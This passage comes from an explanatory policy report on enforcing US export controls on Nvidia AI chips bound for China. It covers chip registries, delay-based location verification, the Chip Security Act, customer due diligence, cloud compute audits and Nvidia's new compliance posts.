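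The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country, but it can still be done, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require companies to use a major courier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it riskier to send the chip from the wrong country. A smuggler might still carry one chip back by hand and give it to the courier, but this gets much harder with many requests at once. If 37 percent of a company's chips were in China and BIS asked for 59, the company would have to bring back about 22 of them within two days.

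The researchers argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centers replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the owner of 136,000 chips would replace about 610 a year, and 59 return requests would add roughly a tenth to that work. A company with 2,000 chips would normally replace nine, so 59 requests would add more than six times its usual number of replacements. BIS could spread its requests over all the owners in a country, but it would then be less likely to catch any one small company.

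BIS could lend owners replacement chips from a reserve while theirs are away. The consulates would need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to limit the cost.

### What a central chip registry would record

Return requests and random samples depend on knowing which chips exist and who should have them. Exporters must keep records of their transactions, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general recordkeeping rule, section 762.2(a) of the EAR, does not cover inventory logs. BIS also holds license applications and export filings, which together show what a buyer has received over the years but not what it still has.

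BIS already requires data centers that it has approved in advance as "validated end users" to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS extend such duties to others and set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, meant to support a worldwide pause or cap on AI computing. Manufacturers would register each advanced chip when they make it, and the registry would record the chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Outside auditors would check the entries, sometimes without warning.

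A registry must also record when a chip goes out of service, because otherwise an owner could report it as scrap and sell it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists checks on the retirement of obsolete chips among the harder problems of controlling AI hardware.

Inspectors could use such records to tell banned chips from permitted ones in the same building. The table shows what an inspector in a Shanghai data center might learn by looking up serial numbers.

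| Chip and registry entry | Likely status | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| H200, licensed to this company | Lawful | Whether the company keeps the license conditions |
| H200, licensed to a company in Beijing | Probably an unlicensed resale | Whether BIS allowed the transfer |
| A800, sold to this company in mid-2023 | Lawful | Whether its use has changed |
| H200, last recorded in Malaysia | Probably smuggled | Who sent it to China |
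| A100, no entry | Unknown | Whether old sales records mention it |
| Chip made after the registry began, no entry | Suspicious | Whether someone altered the serial number |

The registry can reveal the resale because it records who should have each chip, which a simple list of licensed serial numbers does not. It could also expose some forgeries, since a copied serial number would eventually turn up in two places.

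#### Chips sold before the registry

A new registry would have no entries for the chips that Nvidia sold lawfully in earlier years. Old sales records could fill some of the gaps, but they may list only the first buyer, and many chips went through distributors. BIS could also invite owners to register their chips. Honest owners outside China might do so to stay on good terms with suppliers, but owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to, because registering would mean admitting a violation.

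A missing entry would therefore prove little about an old chip. The registry would become more useful as data centers replace older chips, because a missing entry is much more suspicious for a chip made after registration began.

#### Resale abroad

The registry relies on owners to report sales. If a reseller in Thailand sells a server without reporting it, the registry will still list the reseller as the owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest recorded owner responsible if a chip disappears. A reseller would then want to record each sale promptly and to know the buyer. The proposal would go further than the "knowledge" standard in current US law.

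Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate with a registry that covers sales between foreign companies. Some governments have begun to act on their own territory. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure servers reach their intended data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia is now investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported hardware it had imported.

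The November 2026 license requirement covers Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS can attach conditions to a license, so it could also require buyers there to register their chips, report resales and answer return requests. Chips that arrived before the rule would not be covered unless their owners needed new licenses and BIS required them to register all their chips as a condition.

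#### Inspections in China

US officers can't enter a Chinese data center without the consent of its owner and the Chinese authorities. A company that hopes for more licensed H200s has a reason to agree to a visit, but one with only smuggled chips doesn't. The sites that admit inspectors would therefore tend to be those with the least to hide, and their favorable ratings would be weak evidence about sites that weren't inspected.

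A host that agrees to inspections might still show inspectors only its licensed chips. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA once relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider more kinds of information about each country. For chips in China, that information could include procurement notices, trade data and shortages in other countries' inventories.

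Beijing could also obstruct return requests by forbidding companies to hand chips to a US consulate. BIS could deny further licenses to any company that refused, but that threat is weak while Beijing is keeping most licensed chips off the mainland.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting diversion by checking which chips are missing in Malaysia or Singapore. If 59 random requests there revealed that three chips were missing, BIS would know which companies to investigate and could stop their next shipments. It would still have to show that the missing chips had gone to China rather than to another buyer nearby.

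## Finding a chip's location from its own signals

An inspector has time to check only a sample of the chips in a data center. Software could check every chip that is running and connected to a network, as often as needed, by timing each chip's reply to a message. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. A fast reply can prove that a chip in Southeast Asia has not gone to China. The method is much less useful for chips already in China, because it can't show whether they got there lawfully.

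### How the measurement works

The method relies on attestation, a chip's proof of its identity, made with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. It also needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
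3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and verifies the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer keeps on file.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare a reply in advance. The signature shows which chip replied. The dummies in the Super Micro case would have failed at the second step, since a replica with a copied serial number has no key to sign with.

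Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal has covered at most 200t km in both directions together. The chip's greatest possible distance is half of that:

200 × t / 2 = 100t km

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 3 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China. But the 300 km radius also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and reaches about as far as Kuala Lumpur, so the check would not reveal that someone had moved the chip from Singapore to Malaysia without a license.

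A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because internet traffic often takes detours, and both the network equipment and the chip's computation of the signature add delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the method as a tool for export controls. It gives the example of Seoul, from which a signal's round trip to Shanghai takes about as long as one to Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away.

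The same paper gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The table shows both cases, converted to round trips, alongside the Singapore example.

| Server | Chip | Round trip | Greatest distance | Does this rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nearby | 3 ms | 300 km | Yes |
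| Osaka | Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | Yes, narrowly |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | No |

Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so the calculated limit is more than twice the true distance. The limit still excludes China, whose northeastern corner is a little under 1,000 km from Osaka. The Shanghai chip could be anywhere in a circle that also contains all of Japan. Its slow reply would justify an inquiry, but an honest owner's chip could reply just as slowly over a poor connection.

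A more cautious official could calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. The maximum distance is then 150t km, so the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, and the check would no longer rule out China. Based on trial measurements, IAPS suspected that this stricter version might fail to clear a correctly located chip more than half the time. Owners can also deliberately interfere with the timing, so the method is more reliable against ordinary resellers than against a determined state.

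### Prototypes and Nvidia's own software

Developers have already run a basic version on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a full system could run partly on existing infrastructure. The prototype shows that a chip can take part without being designed for this purpose, but not how often the method would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips.

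Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has made the most systematic comparison with other methods. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. His team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify. It found that all the methods it rejected fell short on security, including requests to mail chips in for inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective.

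The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This result does not depend on a single estimate of the amount of smuggling, though it still depends on the range of assumptions the team chose. Feldgoise also said the method has "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a follow-up.

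Nvidia has gone furthest in practice. In December 2025 it announced software that lets data center operators monitor all their AI chips, which it now offers as a free service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server sends readings such as temperature and power use to a cloud service, which displays them by site. Wccftech reports that, according to Nvidia, the software can indicate which country a chip is running in. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a version based on communication delays with its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

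The service runs on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but NVIDIA offers attestation only on the last two. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 are all Hopper chips, so an operator can monitor them but can't use the service to confirm their identity cryptographically. The list of supported chips does not include the generation of the A100 and A800. The software is therefore weakest for the models that China holds as both lawful and smuggled units, and strongest for Blackwell data-center chips, which cannot lawfully reach the country. Hopper's lack of attestation seems to be a limit of NVIDIA's service rather than the hardware, since the earlier prototype ran on an H100.

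Customers could originally choose whether to install the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this limits its value against smugglers, who have no reason to sign up. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin reports that the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips at the time. By comparison, Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000 chips.

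The new requirement gives Nvidia leverage over companies that want to keep buying from it, but little over a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear. Honest dealers may welcome it. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval for chips.

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and they propose recognizing chips by small differences in their hardware instead. In small-scale tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. This result is promising but preliminary, because a few chips are much easier to tell apart than a few hundred thousand.

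### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range matches the figures Transformer reports, 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 chips at the average price in the Chinese contracts C4ADS examined.

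The original IAPS paper gave a more optimistic estimate, that several dozen servers at most would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million in total to set up and maintain for several years. Regions far from China and Russia need only a few servers each, because even a fairly slow reply shows that a chip is not in a restricted country. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia, a server might cover only one large city and its surroundings.

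Neither estimate includes the cost of following up on alarms. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1 percent of them did not reply fast enough, it would have 10,000 chips to investigate, more than five times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal year 2025. Many of these chips would probably share a building or an owner, which would reduce the number of visits, but an agency as small as BIS would still need a way to decide which alarms to ignore.

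### What a location reveals about a mixed stock

The signature identifies a chip, and the timing limits where it can be. To tell whether the chip is lawful, an official also needs a registry or license record of where it belongs. The table shows how much the same check can reveal about different chips.

| Chip and record | Result of the check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| H200, licensed to a company in Shanghai | Too slow to rule out China | Expected, but no proof that this company still has it |
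| H800, sold to a Chinese company in 2023 | No reply | Probably lawful, and never set up to reply |
| H200, recorded in Malaysia | Within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur | Not in China, but the user is unknown |
| H200, recorded in Malaysia | Too slow to rule out China | Possibly diverted, so worth a visit |
| B200, recorded in Malaysia | No reply since delivery | Broken, in storage or diverted, so worth a visit |

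The method works best when lawful and unlawful chips are expected to be in different countries. Some H200s and H800s are in China lawfully, so an official who knows only that one of these chips is in China learns little about whether it is there legally.

Greater precision would help with licensed chips, since a chip licensed for use in Shanghai should not be in Xi'an. Telling which city a chip is in would require landmark servers inside China. Beijing would have to allow them, and IAPS warns that servers within reach of a hostile state are easier to tamper with. According to the same paper, recent techniques have a typical error of just under 10 km when coverage is excellent. That might reveal a transfer to another city, but not an unlicensed sale to a nearby company.

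A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The timing measurements would be identical in both cases. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Nvidia's monitoring of 100,000 chips weakens that objection but does not resolve the one about users.

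#### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information between export and installation, and the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case took place in that period. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong warehouses could not reply either. Some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, and owners of older chips in China have no reason to install new firmware that would reveal where the chips are.

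A missing signal can still be informative if officials know when to expect one. If buyers had to connect each chip within, say, two months of delivery, a company whose servers had gone straight to China would have to explain why none had come online.

If a large number of chips sent no signal, ordinary faults would account for only a small share of them. Megaspeed's gap of 50,000 chips was about 80 times the number that a fleet of its size would normally replace in a year. Monitoring would have given inspectors a list of chips to look for in the warehouses and given Megaspeed a reason to connect them, but it would not have shown whether the chips were in China or in storage.

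### The Chip Security Act

According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS offered general authorizations to foreign data centers that could show their chips had not left the country, and named delay-based verification as one way to do so. That program was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has since removed. The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification.

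In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted regulators both to track chips and to stop those without a proper license from starting up. The bill that he and seven other House members introduced on May 15 was less drastic. It would require makers to include technology to verify a chip's location before export, according to Reuters (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a version in the Senate. Transformer reports that the bill allowed 180 days to implement the requirement.

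Later drafts gave companies more time and more choice. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all the chips
- ping-based verification through a landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves.

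A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extends the deadline to one year.

The bill gained support after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, on March 26. The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*.

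The committee's text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the department a good deal of discretion. It covers chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. An H800 that has stayed with the same Chinese owner and in the same use since 2023 would fall outside it, so the Act would do little to help distinguish banned chips from permitted ones in the existing stock.

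In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the deadlines in this text are too long and that the audits need only be "periodic". A company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, whereas a landmark server can send a challenge at any time. The text lets the Commerce Department choose audits instead of pings, which has the advantage of giving data centers without an internet connection a way to comply.

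Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment by the Act's sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga of Michigan, that would first have the government assess possible mechanisms and incentives for companies to adopt them. In July, the Senate's version was due to include the Act in a package of changes from the defense bill's managers, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks' office. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3.

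The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 9. Negotiators had included it in the joint text of the defense bill, released late on December 8, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in AI chip exports, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

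### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

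Foster's recollection matters less now that Nvidia plans to require its own tool for verifying location. The remaining disagreement is about scale and timing. Trade associations asked in a letter for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because companies can test a system at that scale only by deploying it. A staged rollout that starts with new chips in a few high-risk countries would be one way to resolve this.

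Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but that objection applies only to new hardware. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. One IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months.

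### Backdoors, remote shutdown and lost sales

In the summer of 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a chip, in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and no kill switches, which would let an outsider disable a chip, and that both are bad ideas. It repeated the point when it announced its monitoring software, telling CNBC, "There is no kill switch," in a report that Vietnam Star republished.

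Delay-based verification needs neither feature. The server sends a number and receives a signature, without needing to see the data the chip is processing. IAPS argues that the method lets owners prove a claim about where their chips are without allowing invasive monitoring. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also points to a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

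Chinese buyers still have some reason to worry about what could come next. Foster's first plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody can verify. Once a chip can prove where it is, a later update could make its operation depend on that proof. A law that doesn't require such a feature also gives buyers less protection than one that forbids it.

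New firmware could also contain bugs that attackers could exploit, as could any software that communicates with outside systems. Nvidia has published its monitoring program as open source, so customers can inspect it, but they would still largely have to trust Nvidia about the firmware inside the chip.

Critics warn that foreign customers may turn to Huawei if they distrust chips that report their location. Supporters expect location verification to increase sales instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that it would let BIS approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia. Without it, the Fund says, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which drive buyers to Chinese products, and generous approvals, which allow more smuggling. This argument is plausible for buyers who now need a license because of their neighbors' conduct, but weaker for customers in western Europe,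 who would accept a new check and gain little from it.

In China, the outcome depends more on the government than on the technology. Chinese officials were already limiting purchases of Nvidia chips when no law required location checks, and a tracking requirement would give them another reason to do so. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different doubt, telling Transformer that the strategy makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips.

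## Checking buyers and uses, and who does the checking

A location check cannot show who owns a chip or who is using it. Sellers try to learn this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and officials ask similar questions when they review a license application. In several recent cases, both sellers and officials accepted a buyer that a site visit or a search of company records would have cast doubt on.

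### How a seller checks a buyer

According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare these with local business registers. The two researchers propose a fuller check for high-risk orders. Combined with BIS's red flags, it would have five steps:

1. The seller identifies the buyer's owners, their shares, and its directors and top executives.
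2. It follows the ownership up to the ultimate parent and finds out where that parent has its headquarters.
3. It looks for all these names on US lists of restricted parties, such as the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists.
4. It compares the declared use with the buyer's line of business.
5. It compares the size of the order with the power and floor space at the installation address.

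The second step matters because a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is. A Malaysian buyer may have a local address and local directors but belong to a Singaporean holding company owned by a firm in Beijing. The seller has to search registers in three countries to discover this. Commercial software can do much of the searching, but it can miss an owner if its data are incomplete or out of date.

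Comparing an order with the buyer's line of business works best for buyers with a narrow purpose. An order for thousands of chips from a biology laboratory should prompt questions. The test is much weaker for a cloud company, because renting out chips can explain an order of almost any size. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company with a suitable business.

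A seller can check whether a buyer has enough power to run the chips it orders, which is hard to fake. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a company that orders 1,000 servers needs about 10 megawatts, plus more for cooling. If its lease provides only 2 megawatts, it can run about 200 of them. The seller should confirm the lease with the data center's operator, because a buyer can forge one, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

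A buyer with a real lease for 10 megawatts could still mislead sellers by showing it to three server makers and ordering 10 megawatts' worth of servers from each. Every order would look reasonable to the company that received it. BIS is better placed to notice because it can add up export filings from different sellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online system that would match KYC reports with licenses and shipping records, and flag large buyers for whom no seller had filed a report.

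### Why the check stops at the sale

A KYC check describes the buyer at the time of the order. The buyer may later get a new owner, take on new customers or sell the chips, and the seller has no automatic way of finding out, so Avellar and Grunewald treat KYC as a screen before export rather than a way to monitor chips afterwards.

A check on a buyer in the United States can quickly become outdated if the buyer resells or leases the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners. Some of these companies had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A delivery within the United States is not an export, so the original seller may not have needed a license and may have had little reason to ask about the next customer.

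Nvidia's monitoring software could help a seller keep track of chips after the sale. Companies that want to become official Nvidia cloud partners, particularly in Southeast Asia, now have to enroll in it, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites. But enrolling does not automatically require them to share location data with Nvidia or the US government.

### Auditing the computing power that cloud companies sell

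Once chips are running in a cloud company's data center, an auditor can examine who rents them. In a compute provisioning audit, the auditor uses the provider's records of which chips it assigned to whom, its bills and its usage data to work out how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

Computing used = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

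Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's work achieves. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a customer that rents 512 of them for 30 days at 40 percent utilization performs about 5 × 10^23 operations. That rental is about 369,000 chip-hours (512 chips × 720 hours), roughly 13 percent of what DeepSeek reported for training V3 on the equally fast H800.

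A customer could stay below any limit by renting from eight providers at once. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They would have providers report twice a year and would restrict the audits to large customers, because the records are commercially sensitive.

#### What an audit could reveal about a mixed stock

Audits of this kind are meant to identify customers, but they can also offer evidence about the provider's chips. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 5,000 licensed H200s and 1,000 smuggled ones, rents them out. In 30 days (720 hours), the licensed chips can supply at most 3.6 million chip-hours. If the company billed customers for 4.1 million, it must have used at least 695 other chips.

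The result depends on how busy the data center is. If the company rents out all 6,000 chips 80 percent of the time, it sells about 3.46 million chip-hours, which the 5,000 licensed chips could have supplied alone. The total exceeds their capacity only when the company rents out more than 5,000 / 6,000, or about 83 percent, of its available hours. A company that uses the smuggled chips for its own research would not bill anyone for them, so they would not appear in the total.

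Records that identify each chip would reveal more, since an auditor could compare the serial numbers with licenses. If a company had imported 136,000 chips and only 86,000 ever ran a customer's job, the auditor would also know which 50,000 to ask about, though some might be in storage or in use by the company itself. The audit could not establish how the company acquired any chip, and a company willing to hide chips could leave them out of its logs.

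When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, US rules did not directly regulate cloud access. Who rents the chips matters more under the November 2026 rule, because a supplier's license can now depend on it.

### Licenses for companies with empty offices

BIS can ask for more information than a seller can, and it can refuse a license if the answers are poor. But when it reviewed H200 buyers, it cleared at least two companies that reporters could not find at their listed addresses.

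New Matrix, which planned to build Nvidia's chips into AI servers, is the better documented of the two. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of a New York Times report, describes its registered address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing as an empty shell, with wires hanging where the lights should be. The company was 17 months old when the report appeared in November, so it was less than a year old when it passed the Commerce Department's national security review early that year.

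Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) adds that the building's directory did not list New Matrix and the property managers had no record of it. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm on the Entity List, and with its founder. Two analysts told the newspaper they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The other company, Maginfra, had an office that appeared unused, and analysts link it to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List.

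An empty office does not prove that a business is a front, because the company may work somewhere else. Shared names in company records are weaker evidence than a controlling stake. But a server builder like New Matrix needs a factory, and the reviewers could have asked where it was. The question was more important because a builder handles chips before they reach the user named on a license.

BIS replied that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026, neither of which explains why New Matrix passed. The penalty figure is three times the $108 million in BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025, so the two figures must cover different periods or kinds of penalty.

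Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo argued that China's armed forces would have no good reason to rely on US chips, and noted that Beijing tightly restricts H200 imports. He is right about the restrictions, but his first claim is hard to reconcile with the purchase of two H200s by a university with close military ties. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to enforce the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

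#### A shortage of staff explains little here

BIS is too small to follow every chip, but the H200 has few buyers. People familiar with the approvals told the New York Times that roughly two dozen Chinese firms could buy or handle the chips. Their account is not exact, since they said BYD was among those approved for tens of thousands, while license records published later show 4,000. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), citing the Washington Post, puts the Nvidia total at 580,000, an average of about 24,000 chips for each of 24 firms.

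At this scale, one careful check before licensing could protect more chips than hundreds of inspections after delivery. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 54 checks before licensing decisions, covering all kinds of goods. Another two dozen would have added noticeably to that work, but would have been feasible if China had allowed the visits. Even without access, someone could have telephoned the property managers. The failure therefore seems to be due more to priorities than to money.

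### What Nvidia asked about Megaspeed

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported on October 2, 2026, that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Two months later, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators how the company had assessed Megaspeed.

When Megaspeed applied to become a customer in 2023, it had no reported revenue, and an apparent shell company had taken it over days earlier. Nvidia lawyer Teter nevertheless testified that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). BIS's general guidance lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag. Many honest cloud startups would fit that description, so Megaspeed's background didn't justify refusing it outright, but it was a reason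 to ask who owned the company and who would pay for its chips, which eventually cost more than $4.6 billion.

Teter also said Nvidia did not tell the US government when it put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list for refusing inspections in Malaysia. BIS was already suspicious by then, but the refusal would have been useful evidence. When asked whether he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed, Teter answered, "I don't think I know that even today." He gave the interview on December 2, six days before prosecutors brought their new indictment.

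### Who should do the checking

BIS, the exporter and an independent auditor could each do most of these checks. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting private auditors, but Avellar and Grunewald favor one, and Onni Aarne and Grunewald set out the idea in a separate IAPS report.

| Checker | Access | Incentive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | License applications and export filings; needs consent to enter foreign sites | No sales to protect, but exposed to political pressure | Taxpayers; requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 |
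| Exporter | Orders, payments and direct contact; can make inspections a condition of sale | Earns money if the buyer passes | Small compared with revenue |
| Accredited auditor | Whatever the contract or license allows | Depends on who selects and pays it | Fees, plus supervision by BIS |

The $450 million that the Trump administration requested would have to cover all of BIS's work, from writing rules to inspecting goods unrelated to AI. It is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went from one buyer to China within a few weeks, which was $510 million. While the request was pending, Avellar and Grunewald judged that even the full amount would not close the agency's resource gap. They also blamed outdated technology.

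More money would not protect BIS from political pressure. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Treasury and three other departments or offices had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". Bessent was publicly criticizing the commerce secretary at the time, so this is only his side of the dispute. It does show that a well-staffed agency can still decline to act on a warning.

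Exporters know the most about their customers but have the least reason to turn them away. Private auditors would not be selling the chips, but an auditor that depends on the exporter for its next contract may be reluctant to find problems. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

The January 2026 rule's conditions for testing laboratories offer a partial model. BIS could likewise bar auditors from having a stake in the deals they check, and assign them to exporters at random. It could also recheck a sample of their reports. If it rechecked 5 percent of all reports and an auditor had falsified 59, it would have about a 95 percent chance of rechecking at least one of the false ones. This would take far fewer officials than if BIS did every audit itself, but the rechecks would have to be good enough to detect the falsehood.

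### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia began to tighten its own program before the Megaspeed affair became a scandal. In July 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked stricter checks to the investigations of Super Micro. But Estrada reports that Nvidia's May 2026 proxy statement said the company still had no chief compliance officer, although it had trade compliance teams and a board committee that oversaw them.

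On November 17, Nvidia announced another board committee, for national security and export controls. It has three members, meets at least once a quarter and works with outside experts. One member, Stephen Neal, also chairs the older committee, so there is some continuity with the earlier oversight.

On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer, a head of security, and a vice president to oversee intelligence and national security matters worldwide. All three will report to Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive a week earlier. The compliance chief will also report to the board. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, Nvidia had first planned to have the compliance chief report through a committee.

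Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that it is normal for a compliance chief to report to both the chief executive and the board. He thinks the important question is who can hire and fire the compliance chief and set the pay. This is especially important at Nvidia because the board's investigation concerns Huang himself, and a compliance chief who wanted to reopen the Megaspeed file would need protection from him.

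Conflicting testimony about the no-sell decision is another reason for a clear reporting line. Teter said he told Huang "right away", but Huang told the Senate he was not immediately aware of the decision. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, accused Huang of lying, and Nvidia had no immediate comment. The discrepancy could also be a matter of memory, and a written report to the board would have settled it. On December 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer* that a search firm was looking for someone to fill the post.

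### How far a manufacturer should answer for resale

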